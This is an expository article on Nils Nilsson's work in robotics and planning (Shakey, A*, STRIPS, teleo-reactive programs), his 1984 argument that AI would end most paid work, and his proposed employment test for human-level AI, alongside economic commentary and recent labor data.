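# Nils Nilsson on full automation and human-level AI

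## Nilsson's career and the machines he built, 1961–1994

Nils John Nilsson (1933–2019) was an American computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence for about fifty years, first at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and then at Stanford University. Computer scientists know him mainly for a robot, a search method and a planning program. He also made two claims with implications well beyond computer science. In 1984 he argued that AI would end most paid work and that people should welcome this. In 2005 he proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. By human-level AI he meant machines that could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He made both claims after years of building machines that perceive, plan and act, and how well those machines worked is relevant to how much weight the claims deserve.

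Nilsson earned his doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1958, served in the US Air Force until 1961 and then spent 23 years at SRI, according to Stanford News' *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86* (2019). He first worked there on neural networks and statistical methods, and he led SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1980 to 1984. He was president of the AAAI, the field's main American scientific society, in 1982–83, and in his 1983 presidential address he called for general-purpose programs that would keep learning as long as they ran. In 1985 Stanford made the unusual choice to hire him from outside to chair its computer science department, and he oversaw its move into the School of Engineering. He stepped down as chair in 1990, retired in 1995 and died on 23 April 2019.

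### Shakey

From 1966 to 1972, Nilsson and his colleagues at SRI built and ran Shakey, a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator that could find its way between rooms and push boxes. Charles Rosen, who founded the AI group, conceived the project, and the Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) sponsored it. The cart carried a television camera, an optical range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. A radio link connected it to a large stationary computer, which ran the programs.

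*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the team's technical reports, including the ground rules of 1966. The team wanted a large environment and programs that could plan in it, and kept everything else simple. It dismissed articulated limbs and delicate grasping as irrelevant to the project. It also decided against extensive research on visual pattern recognition, though it conceded that perception was probably among the most important problems in designing such a machine.

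The system had five levels. The lowest was the vehicle. The second consisted of elementary commands such as "roll" and "tilt", and the third of packaged skills such as "push" and "go to", each with its own checks for errors. The fourth was a planner called STRIPS, which combined the skills into plans, and the fifth was an executive program called PLANEX, which ran the plans and monitored the results. The programs all shared a model of the world, a list of logical sentences about rooms, doors, boxes and the robot's own position. The list began with 170 sentences in the main experiments. The robot perceived by correcting this list from camera pictures, planned by searching for a sequence of skills that would make some new sentence true, and acted by running the skills and checking the list again.

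In one experiment, an operator typed a command in simple English telling Shakey to block a certain door of a room with a clock on the wall, using a certain box. STRIPS produced a plan to drive through an intermediate room into the clock room and push the box into place. It stored the plan in a general form, with blanks for the names of the rooms, doors and box. While Shakey was crossing the intermediate room, the experimenters put an extra box in front of the exit. A vision routine detected an obstacle in the path, another routine measured it, and the program added it to the model as a new box. PLANEX then filled in the plan's blanks differently to give a route through another room, and Shakey completed the task. When the operator next asked Shakey to clear the blocked door, STRIPS reused four steps of the stored plan.

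The 1966 objectives had included improving performance with training. By the end, Shakey could store plans, an ability the team said "might be regarded as a form of learning".

Shakey also depended on surroundings that its builders had simplified. They painted the boxes in uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and ran a dark baseboard along light walls. Its vision still made mistakes, and Nilsson (2010) called it "really quite primitive" in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, his history of the field. The programs often merged two walls that met at a corner into one, and shadows and reflections caused false alarms about obstacles. He also quoted the team's own account of the "dull sort of place" that robots of the period inhabited, where nothing changed unless the robot changed it and the robot had to finish one problem before starting another. Shakey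 was also slow. The roboticist Moravec (1998) wrote in *Shakey the robot* that it could make and carry out its plans "on a very good day", over a period of hours.

### A*

A robot that drives around obstacles needs a way to find a short route. The general problem, which also comes up in routing telephone calls and laying out circuit boards, is to find the path through a network of points that minimizes a total such as distance. Mathematicians had methods that guaranteed finding this path but took little account of how much computing they required, while AI programmers had rules of thumb that saved computing but generally guaranteed nothing. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, combined the two approaches in a method called A* (pronounced "A star"). It is a form of heuristic search, which uses an estimate to decide which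 options are most promising and tries those first.

A* gives every point n that it has found a way to reach the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost that remains from n to the goal. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination. The method keeps a list of open points, at first only the start. It takes the open point with the lowest f. If that point is the goal, the search is over. Otherwise the method "expands" the point: it computes f for each neighbour and puts the new ones on the list. If it finds a cheaper way to a point that it had already dealt with, it opens that point again.

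Take a start S, a goal G and two points between them, A and B. The step from S to A costs 1 and the step from S to B costs 4. From A to G costs 6, and from B to G costs 1. Let the estimates be h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 1. Expanding S gives

- f(A) = 1 + 5 = 6
- f(B) = 4 + 1 = 5

so A* expands B, although A is much nearer to the start. From B it reaches G at a cost of 4 + 1 = 5. Nothing remains to be travelled at the goal, so f(G) is 5 as well, which is lower than the 6 that A still offers. A* stops there and never expands A. The route through A would have cost 7.

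The guarantee holds as long as h never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose the shortest route has length C. Until the search ends, some open point lies on that route with its g already exact. Its h is at most the true remaining distance, so its f is at most C. A goal reached by a longer route has an f above C, so A*, which always takes the lowest f, will take the point on the shortest route first. (The proof also requires every step to have at least some fixed positive length; otherwise the search might never end.) The argument fails if h overestimates. With h(B) = 4 in the example, f(B) rises to 8, so A* expands A, reaches G by a route of length 7 and stops with the wrong answer.

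Setting h to zero everywhere is also safe, but it gives the search no guidance. The closer h comes to the true cost from below, the fewer points A* generally expands. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael argued that, if the estimates are consistent with one another, no method with the same information and the same guarantee expands fewer points.

Nilsson contributed less to A\* than its usual association with him suggests. According to Saylor Academy's *Overview of A\* Search and Analysis of Performance*, he first proposed an existing algorithm that used only h, Raphael suggested adding g, and Hart worked out the condition on h. The algorithm outlasted the robot by decades. Nilsson later reported that the technical chief of a vehicle-navigation company told Hart in 2002 that most of that industry computed its routes with a variant of A\*.

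### STRIPS

Finding a route is of no use to a robot that does not yet know where it needs to go, or why. For that Shakey needed a program that could reason about facts. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described one, whose name stands for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It represents an action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand), a delete list (sentences that the action may make false) and an add list (sentences that it makes true). Their description of pushing an object k from place m to place n comes to this:

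- Preconditions: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

Now suppose the robot is at place a, a box is at place b, and the goal is to have the box at place d. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the sentences in its model and fails. It treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the current state and the goal, and searches for an action whose add list would let the proof continue. Pushing the box to d would do that, but the preconditions require the robot to be at b. Being at b becomes a subgoal, which the action "go to b" achieves. The plan is to go to b and then push the box to d. Fikes and Nilsson borrowed this difference-reducing strategy from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver.

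If the model also contains a second box, neither list mentions it, and STRIPS keeps the sentence about it unchanged. This convention, the program's main technical contribution, dealt with the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier technical note, *STRIPS*, illustrated the problem with a planner that their colleague Cordell Green had built entirely on theorem proving. Green had to supply rules stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and after each simulated move the program might have to prove again that a box had stayed in place.

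Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called STRIPS "extremely limited" in both the issues it addressed and the complexity of the problems it could solve, and its answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed". The program assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed except through the plan. Most research on automatic planning still built on it for many years. Fikes and Nilsson thought such severe simplifications might have been necessary for any early progress.

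After Shakey carried out a step, the physical world often differed from what the planner had predicted, a further difficulty that programs for chess or puzzles had been able to ignore. PLANEX therefore used a table of the facts that had to hold at each point for the rest of the plan to work. After every action, it searched the table backward from the goal until it found a point whose facts were all true, and it continued from there. It could skip steps that had become unnecessary by luck and repeat steps that had failed. If no point fitted, STRIPS had to make a new plan.

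### Teleo-reactive programs

PLANEX checked the world only between actions. In 1994 Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed programs that check it all the time, and he traced the idea back to Shakey's packaged skills and PLANEX's tables. A teleo-reactive program directs an agent toward a goal (hence "teleo") while responding to changes around it (hence "reactive"). It is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The first true condition from the top selects the action, and the action goes on only while that condition remains the first true one. Nilsson's program for driving a robot to a given location has three rules:

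1. at the location → do nothing
2. facing the location → move forward
3. in all other cases → rotate

If someone shoves the robot sideways while it is moving forward, it no longer faces the location. The rotate rule then takes control until the robot faces the location again, and the robot resumes moving forward. If someone picks it up and sets it down at the location, it stops. The programmer did not have to foresee either event, and the robot does not have to make a new plan.

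To write such a list, the programmer starts with the goal and works backward, choosing actions that each normally bring about a condition higher in the list. If every action does this and at least one condition is true in every situation, the program always reaches its goal when sensing and action are free of error. It still reaches the goal despite occasional errors, as long as actions "usually" have their normal effects. Nilsson chose not to define "usually" more precisely.

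He and his students tried the method on simulated robots that built structures out of bars while other robots changed the scene around them. They also ran it on a real mobile robot with rings of infrared and sonar sensors. The robot followed walls and corridors, and it kept going when people shared the hallway or deliberately tried to confuse it. These were simple tasks, and Nilsson called the experiments preliminary. One drawback of the method is that the program keeps evaluating conditions that mostly have no bearing on the current situation. Another is that the program tolerates setbacks so well that it can work passably with bugs still in it, and those bugs then cause trouble inside larger programs.

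### From a planning robot to a general worker

Early work on vision gave the Shakey team a new respect for the complexity of seeing in the real world, and they judged their first step toward a general capability to be "very small indeed". By 1994 Nilsson had a robust way to control action, but he placed it in the middle layer of a larger system that would also have to perceive, select goals, model its environment, plan and learn. He wrote that building the model of the environment and keeping it up to date was a major research problem of its own. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture* (2001), he proposed one way to link perception, model and action in a robot.

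DARPA declined to continue Shakey in 1972, when the agency was turning from basic research toward applications. The SRI group then talked DARPA into paying for a "computer-based consultant", which Nilsson described as pretty much the same research, except that a person, not the robot, carried out the planned tasks. In 2010, he thought Shakey had been "perhaps, a bit ahead of its time", since practical robots with its abilities would have needed much more research and better computers.

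Nilsson had sounded more hopeful in April 1984, in his introduction to the collected Shakey reports. He wrote that powerful computers had become so much smaller and cheaper that autonomous robots were a much more realistic prospect than fifteen years earlier.

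## The 1984 argument that AI would end most paid work

Two months after that introduction, Nilsson (1984) reasoned in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* that people should welcome the end of most paid work as such machines took it over, since most people would probably rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He wrote that many feared it instead because they relied on jobs for income and also for recognition, company and a sense of purpose.

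Nilsson had already presented the argument in August 1983, at the main international AI conference, held in Karlsruhe, and in an outline for a meeting in Laxenburg, near Vienna. The outline appears in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, eds., 1983), and the full article became a chapter of the book from the meeting, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, ed., 1986).

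In the article, Nilsson reported that many AI scientists believed machines would equal and surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in ...". He came closer to making his own forecast in the outline. Its first proposition is that within about 50 years, or by about 2033, advances in AI and the rest of computing would let machines take over "all (or very nearly all)" work, both mental and physical. This proposition is about what machines could do by then, which may be well ahead of what employers use them for.

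### From cheap machines to a vanishing labor share

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI will be able to do whatever people do at work, and do it cheaply. (Nilsson later built his employment test on the same idea.)
2. Demand for goods and services is large but finite.
3. Producers try to reduce each part of their costs, and human labor is one part. Nilsson called this the law of reduction.
4. What producers pay for labor is the same money that workers receive as labor income.
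5. So the labor share, the part of all income that people earn by working, shrinks toward insignificance.

Step 4 only combines the earlier steps. Step 2 is needed because cheaper production could otherwise increase output so much that employers hired as many people as before. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is not quite sufficient as stated. A producer that halves the hours of labor in each product does not cut its labor costs if the hourly wage doubles in the meantime.

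Economists of the time disagreed about where automation was heading. Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had driven off the farms, a view close to Nilsson's. Yet he and his colleague Faye Duchin estimated that intensive automation over the following twenty years would save only about 10 per cent of the labor otherwise needed to produce the same goods. Their estimate covered the automation then in sight, so it does not show what would happen if machines could do everything, but it does suggest that the change would start slowly. Nilsson allowed one or two generations for the transition.

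### Would people find other work?

James Albus, a robotics engineer whose ideas Nilsson otherwise drew on heavily, held that work is unlimited because people will always want more done than there are workers to do it. Nilsson replies in his outline that an expanding economy may well create new jobs, but machines will do those jobs too. If step 1 is true, this is a good reply, and it makes the claim about finite demand unnecessary, because endless demand doesn't help workers if machines can meet any new demand more cheaply.

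Other AI researchers who wrote for the Laxenburg meeting hoped services would provide work. Margaret Boden, of the University of Sussex, expected AI to decimate traditional factory and office jobs and free people for caring, teaching and leisure work. She was unsure whether there would be enough of this work, since AI might apply to every job where human contact was not essential. Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale thought teachers would spend less time correcting homework and more on the social side of school. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University was the least worried, expecting AI to create many more jobs than it destroyed.

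Nilsson gave little weight to the objection that displaced workers could move into services, since his first proposition already covered nearly all work. A stronger form of the objection than the one he answered is that some jobs may survive because customers want a person even where a machine could do the task, a preference that no advance in AI removes. The force of this objection depends on how many such jobs there are and what they pay.

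Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who had also won the Nobel prize in economics, raised a harder objection. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that workers can stay employed where they are relatively most productive. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 letters or cook 10 meals, and a person can write 5 letters or cook 4 meals. The machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could have written 10 letters and the person only 1.25, so it makes sense to let the person cook.

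This argument from comparative advantage holds only while machine time is scarce. Nilsson assumed that AI capital would cost almost nothing, so the employer could get a second machine to do the cooking. The person could still find work by charging less than the second machine costs, but that may be too little to live on. Comparative advantage shows that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't determine how much they will earn.

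### What Simon's equation requires

Simon also had an argument about wages. In a competitive economy that has settled down, the price of a product just covers the payments to labor and capital. If the price is 1, then

wage × labor time + (1 + interest) × capital = 1

where labor time and capital are the amounts needed to make one unit of the product. Some invented numbers show what follows. Let labor time be 0.5, capital 0.4 and interest 5 per cent. Capital takes 1.05 × 0.4 = 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for labor. The wage is 0.58 / 0.5 = 1.16, and the labor share is 58 per cent.

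If automation cuts labor time to 0.1 and nothing else changes, 0.42 still goes to capital and 0.58 to labor, so the wage rises to 5.8. The labor share stays at 58 per cent because it always equals 1 − (1 + interest) × capital, which does not depend on labor time. The share can fall only if production needs more capital or capital earns a higher return.

Nilsson did not show that either would happen. Taken alone, his assumption that AI capital would be nearly free even weakens his argument, because lowering the capital requirement in the example from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the labor share to 79 per cent.

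The other half of his premise, that machines can do everything, can still support his conclusion. Suppose that a further 0.01 of capital can replace the last 0.1 of labor time. A firm can then produce with 0.41 of capital and no workers. Since 1 / 0.41 is about 2.44, capital can now earn a return of 144 per cent, and a worker can ask no more than the replacement would cost, which is 2.44 × 0.01, or about 0.024 per unit of output. The wage drops to 0.24 and the labor share to 2.4 per cent. More saving would not bring the return back down in this example, because machines can now produce more machines without workers, although land, energy or materials might run short.

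The labor share collapses when machines can cheaply replace the last worker, but it need not collapse while production still requires a little human labor. Nilsson based his argument on the habit of cutting costs, which is present in both cases. Robert Solow, the economist known for the modern theory of growth, conceded Nilsson's point only if machines became as complete a substitute for people as Nilsson supposed.

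### Income without employment

Nilsson expected a richer world in which, under the existing rules, most people would be poor because they had no wages. In the outline he wrote that at least one stable economic system could separate income from employment. His article discussed several ways of getting there:

- wide ownership of company shares
- Albus's National Mutual Fund, a public fund that would invest in industry and pay dividends to all citizens
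- government transfers
- a shorter working week
- taxes on automation
- public works.

A shorter work week and public works still pay people through jobs, so they could only be temporary measures. Nilsson also disliked make-work because it has people do unnecessary and usually unpleasant things for income they could have received directly. Dividends and transfers would still provide income if nobody had a job.

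Nilsson opposed slowing automation. He approvingly quoted Albus's warning that military conflict was inevitable unless rising industrial productivity made the world's growing population richer. The outline calls the transition probably the hardest challenge of all and leaves it to "enlightened leaders and an informed citizenry".

Readers attacked this last part more effectively than the technical premise. AI Magazine printed five letters and Nilsson's answers in its Winter 1985 issue, under the heading *AI's Impact on Employment*. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that after 50 years of great progress in automation, far more people had jobs than in the 1930s, but that automation had brought one personal tragedy after another to those it displaced. He asked how often a factory's workers had voted on whether to automate. Nilsson replied that a vote between keeping a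 dull job and losing both the job and the income was a "rigged election". He said workers should have a third choice, in which the factory automates and the added productivity funds an income for them without the job. He admitted that technologists could supply only the technical half of this choice.

Joop Schopman of Utrecht asked who would supply the other half. He wrote that the owners of fully automated factories would move to "better tax paradises" rather than finance the state, and that no country could prepare for this alone. This is a basic objection to every remedy on Nilsson's list that depends on taxes. Nilsson replied only that Schopman seemed to have no solutions of his own.

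Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida read the article as a promise that more goods would end envy and despair, and objected that Nilsson had ignored the minerals this would use up and the pollution it would cause. He also expected resentment among those who still had to work. Nilsson replied that he had made no such promise and that envy might even increase. He agreed that pollution and the depletion of resources were as serious as the problems he had discussed. He saw income distribution and the rewarding use of time as problems, but not unemployment itself. A fourth reader, Robert Park, doubted that machines would ever learn a language just by listening and observing, or do original AI research. Nilsson answered that he would not want to bet on such barriers holding.

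### What changed by 2015

Three decades later, Nilsson returned to the subject in *The Future of Work*, a short essay for a series that started in August 2015, according to Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work and Workers* (2015). He repeats his economic argument from 1983, that automation will make society much richer and create jobs, but that machines will be able to do many of those jobs too. He also repeats several remedies, including shorter working weeks and share ownership by all citizens, and adds a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level.

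By 2015 he was still optimistic about the machines and the wealth they would bring, but he had lost most of his confidence in the transition. He wrote that nobody yet had good answers to unemployment caused by automation, and he now expected lasting unemployment above all among unskilled and poorly educated people. He wondered whether an "outmoded 20th-century political system" would block the necessary changes until serious unrest followed, and whether critics would dismiss them as socialism. He also worried more about free time. In 1983 he had seen ample evidence that people could live rewarding lives without working for an income. In 2015 he still listed crafts, sports, study and volunteering as ways to spend free time, but added drugs, theft and gang warfare.

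### Full automation in recent economics

Economists now study Nilsson's premise. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing systems can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. He calls other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, supplementary.

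In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not prevent this. If some bottleneck tasks were left to people, machine output would grow while human output stayed fixed, and the human tasks would limit growth. It therefore becomes worthwhile to use computing power for those tasks too. An hour of human work is then worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. This puts a ceiling on total labor income while output keeps growing with computing power, so the labor share goes to zero. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing power, labor can receive at most 10 per cent of income when machines supply 900 units, and at most 1 per cent when they supply 9,900.

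Restrepo gives a proper reason for Nilsson's fifth step but does not predict unemployment. In his model, people can keep working and on average earn more than before, but their earnings become a tiny part of a vast economy. Services would not prevent this. Where only people do supplementary work, their pay stays below the cost of automating it, and Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up even for the missing human touch of a therapist.

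The result depends on machines being able to do all work, whereas Nilsson's case is "very nearly all." *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the share of tasks that are automated approaches 100 per cent. Labor income collapses under some conditions, but it can survive if technology makes people productive enough in the few tasks they keep, or if capital per worker grows fast enough, to offset the shrinking number of tasks.

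How easily AI can replace people matters even without full automation. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labor share only if AI and labor are good substitutes, meaning that a 1 per cent change in their relative cost shifts their relative use by more than 1 per cent. With the paper's chosen values, a 1 per cent increase in AI lowers the labor share by about 0.1 per cent while wages rise.

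Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find the same combination in historical data. The US labor share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the changes that lowered it also raised output. A falling labor share therefore does not prove that workers are getting poorer. But a falling share cannot keep raising wages all the way to Nilsson's end point, because in their model, for a given amount of capital per worker, the wage is zero when the labor share is zero. They also warn that the outcome depends on who owns the capital. Their favourable example is Norway, whose state fund invests the country's oil profits in a way that probably benefits most citizens. Albus's National Mutual Fund was based on a similar idea.

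### What the employment data of 2026 measure

The most detailed current evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees through June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

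Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and base pay had changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mostly to support their own work.

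Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In a companion summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

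Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other data and methods have produced a range of results. US government records show broadly the same pattern by age and industry. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

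These figures neither confirm nor refute Nilsson's prediction, which was about what would happen once machines could do nearly all work cheaply. He allowed a generation or two for the economy to adjust, while the studies cover less than four years, during which most firms were still learning what to use AI for. The figures do give some evidence of where the change begins. In 2015 Nilsson expected the unskilled and the poorly educated to suffer most, but the clearest losses so far are among young people in occupations that rely on the formal, written-down knowledge that schools and universities teach.

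## Proposals for general-purpose machines and the employment test, 1983–2005

Nilsson's economic argument assumed machines that could do nearly every job, which nobody could build in 1983. That same year, he described the kind of program he thought the field should work toward. He returned to the subject in 1995 and 2005, when he also proposed a way to measure the field's progress.

### A program that is never turned off

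In *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, his presidential address to the AAAI (AI Magazine, 1983), Nilsson held that the core of AI was knowledge stated in sentences like those of formal logic, together with methods for reasoning from them. Shakey's list of facts about rooms and boxes was an example. He had taken a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1982), comparing the field to applied mathematics because its languages and techniques could serve many subjects. He thought researchers should usually care more about the form of these languages than about the facts people express in them, though common-sense knowledge was a notable exception.

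Sentences suit a general-purpose machine because a program can use them for purposes their author never considered. The sentence "box 3 is in the hall", for example, can help it plan a route or answer a question about missing stock.

Nilsson named several challenges to this view. The "dead duck" challenge was that the approach had no future. The "iconic" challenge was that much knowledge is better kept in something like a picture or a working model. If a robot moves a box on an internal map, for instance, the distances from the box to all the walls change at once, whereas a robot with a list of sentences has to correct each distance separately. According to the "holistic" challenge, knowledge does not divide into separate statements in the first place. The "kludge" challenge was that intelligence has no tidy core and consists of a great many makeshift mechanisms. The dispute was a live one.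 The next article in the same issue, by Alex Pentland and Martin Fischler, had the subtitle *Up Against the Wall, Logic Imperialists!*

In the address, Nilsson also made a proposal that does not depend on the dispute over logic. He wanted researchers to build a "computer individual", a program that runs indefinitely, keeps updating its model of the world, and learns from its own history. AI programs of the time usually worked on one problem and stopped once they had solved it or failed. A program that keeps running may draw more false conclusions from one it stored earlier, so it needs a way to trace and withdraw its mistakes.

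### Why the field had specialized

Most researchers turned from programs with general problem-solving ability to programs that are highly competent in only one narrow field. Nilsson described this major shift in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) and called the narrower programs performance programs. He had helped develop one at SRI, the expert system PROSPECTOR, which advised geologists looking for minerals.

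He explained the shift most vividly in the abstract of a talk, *Routes to the Summit*, by comparing human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The first stretches were easy, and the climbers expected to reach the top soon. Then critics pointed out that all the early successes were on "limited" terrain. One obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, in which a program with ten options at every step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps. Another was brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail on problems slightly outside the area they were built for. Some climbers gave up the summit and said it was nobler to help people along the way. Others developed better equipment, such as new methods of statistical learning, which proved so useful in biology, business and defense that more climbers left the mountain.

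On this account, researchers turned away from general intelligence as much because of success as because of failure. This matters when measuring progress by jobs, because a field can automate a good deal of paid work while hardly anyone in it is trying to build a general machine.

Nilsson forecast in 1995 that AI was beginning another transition, back toward programs with general, humanlike competence. These would use narrow "performance programs" as tools, much as people use calculators. The work on narrow programs would therefore still be useful, because a general program could call on a specialized one for a diagnosis or a schedule without having that skill itself.

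In the slides for a lecture to Stanford students, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson wrote that "little work is being done" toward human-level AI. But the design he described has since become common. Assistants built on language models now use a calculator or a short program for arithmetic, look up facts with a search engine and run other software to finish a task.

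### The employment test

Nilsson's essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* appeared in an anniversary issue of AI Magazine in 2005. Because he defined human-level AI by paid work, he proposed in the essay to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Until they can, the measure of progress is the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length.

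Nilsson took the jobs for his test from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500, and printed a sample of 22. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected some colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult. Since people do all of these jobs, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

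In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether it is a person or a machine. Another article in the anniversary issue, Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005), lists critics' complaints that the test was too behavioral, too oriented to language and not grounded in the physical world. Cohen himself wanted tests that would help researchers make progress. Nilsson's employment test avoids some of these complaints because it includes jobs that require physical work, such as washing dishes. It can also show gradual progress, since the fraction of jobs that machines can do can rise year by year, while the Turing test is pass or fail. But it is just as behavioral as Turing's, because a machine gets credit for doing a job acceptably, whatever goes on inside it.

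For the same reason, the score does not depend on the number of machines. Engineers could in principle reach 100 per cent with 1,500 separate performance programs, each able to do only one job. Nilsson argued against that route in the same essay. He wanted educable systems, which are general-purpose programs that can learn and be taught any of the thousands of human jobs. They would start with "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities", including the ability to improve through learning.

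In his 2008 lecture, Nilsson gave three examples of this approach. Alan Turing had suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Nicholas Cassimatis proposed a "cognitive substrate", a small set of basic mechanisms on which a program could build its other abilities. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the program had enough to learn more on its own. Nilsson did not claim to know whether this approach or a rival would succeed.

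He also quoted Turing's observation that one universal computer can replace many special machines, because programming it for a new job is office work rather than engineering. An educable system would also replace much of the programming with teaching. This is the main practical argument for it, because employers constantly change what a job involves, and with special programs each change means more work for programmers.

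Nilsson's test and his preferred design must therefore be judged separately. A rising score on the test is evidence that machines can do more work. To show that machines are becoming more general, researchers would also have to report how much new engineering each additional job required.

### What the score depends on

"The fraction of these jobs" can be measured by occupation, by worker or by wages. Suppose an economy has ten occupations and 100 workers. Eight of the occupations employ five people each, and the other two employ 30 each. If machines can do the eight small occupations, the score by occupation is 80 per cent. The score by worker is only 40 per cent, because those eight occupations employ 40 of the 100 workers. If people in the small occupations also earn twice as much as the others, the score by wages is 80 / 140, or 57 per cent.

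Nilsson's use of a list of job classifications suggests that he meant to count occupations. This is a reasonable way to measure the range of work machines can do, but the score then depends on how finely the list divides work. If statisticians split one of the two large occupations into three, the score drops from 80 per cent to 8 / 12, or 67 per cent, although the machines can do the same work as before. Counting workers avoids this problem and is more relevant to how many people automation could displace. Counting wages best fits his argument about the labor share.

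The list of jobs also has to stay the same. If employers stop hiring for jobs that machines have taken over, and statisticians replace those jobs on the list with new ones that only people can do, the score will fall because automation succeeded.

The word "acceptably" sets a standard for quality but not for cost. A robot that cleans a hotel room well for $500 would count, though it would be too expensive for hotels to use. Katja Grace and colleagues included cost in their definition of "high-level machine intelligence" for a 2017 survey of AI researchers. The definition, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence*, requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

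### Objections to measuring AI by jobs

A job consists of several tasks, and employers rearrange them when they bring in machines. In a chapter on testing AI for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process rather than simply doing what people did before. A measure of human-level ability may then be irrelevant to how useful the technology is. A receptionist, for example, answers the telephone, greets visitors and notices when something is wrong. An employer might give the telephone to software, put a check-in screen by the door and leave the rest to the security guard. The receptionist's job would then no longer exist, even though no machine could do all of it.

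Nilsson could reply that his test measures what machines can do and does not forecast employment. That is a good defense of the test as a measure of AI, but it means the score has no direct link to the number of people out of work. José Hernández-Orallo, in another OECD chapter, would classify AI systems by their underlying abilities instead of by skills or performance on tasks. This might also better distinguish an educable system from a collection of special-purpose programs, though measuring an ability is harder than checking whether a task was done.

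The test also covers only paid work. A parent who looks after a sick child does much the same work as a home health aide, but that work appears in no list of jobs. This omission is partly offset because many kinds of unpaid work have a paid counterpart, and Nilsson's sample includes both housekeeping and care. A worse problem is that apparently automatic systems can depend on hidden labor, such as that of remote operators who take control when a machine gets stuck. The test should count all the labor that remains. If ten security robots replace ten guards but need two remote operators, the job is 80 per cent automated, rather than fully automated.

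The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers behind the payroll study of young workers, objects to the goal itself, which he called the "Turing Trap" in 2022. He accepts that human-like AI could bring soaring productivity and more leisure. But as machines become better substitutes for workers, he argues, people lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI instead helps people do things they could not do before, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they produce. He also expects this kind of AI to create far more value, because it leads to new products and services. In his view, technologists, executives and policymakers all have too strong an incentive to automate.

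This bears on Nilsson because he wanted his test to guide research. In his defense, the same general ability can replace a worker or assist one, and the employer decides which. Assistance can also eliminate jobs. If a tool lets one paralegal do the work of three, a firm without more cases to handle needs fewer paralegals. Nilsson also wanted people to live on dividends or transfers, which do not depend on their bargaining power as workers.

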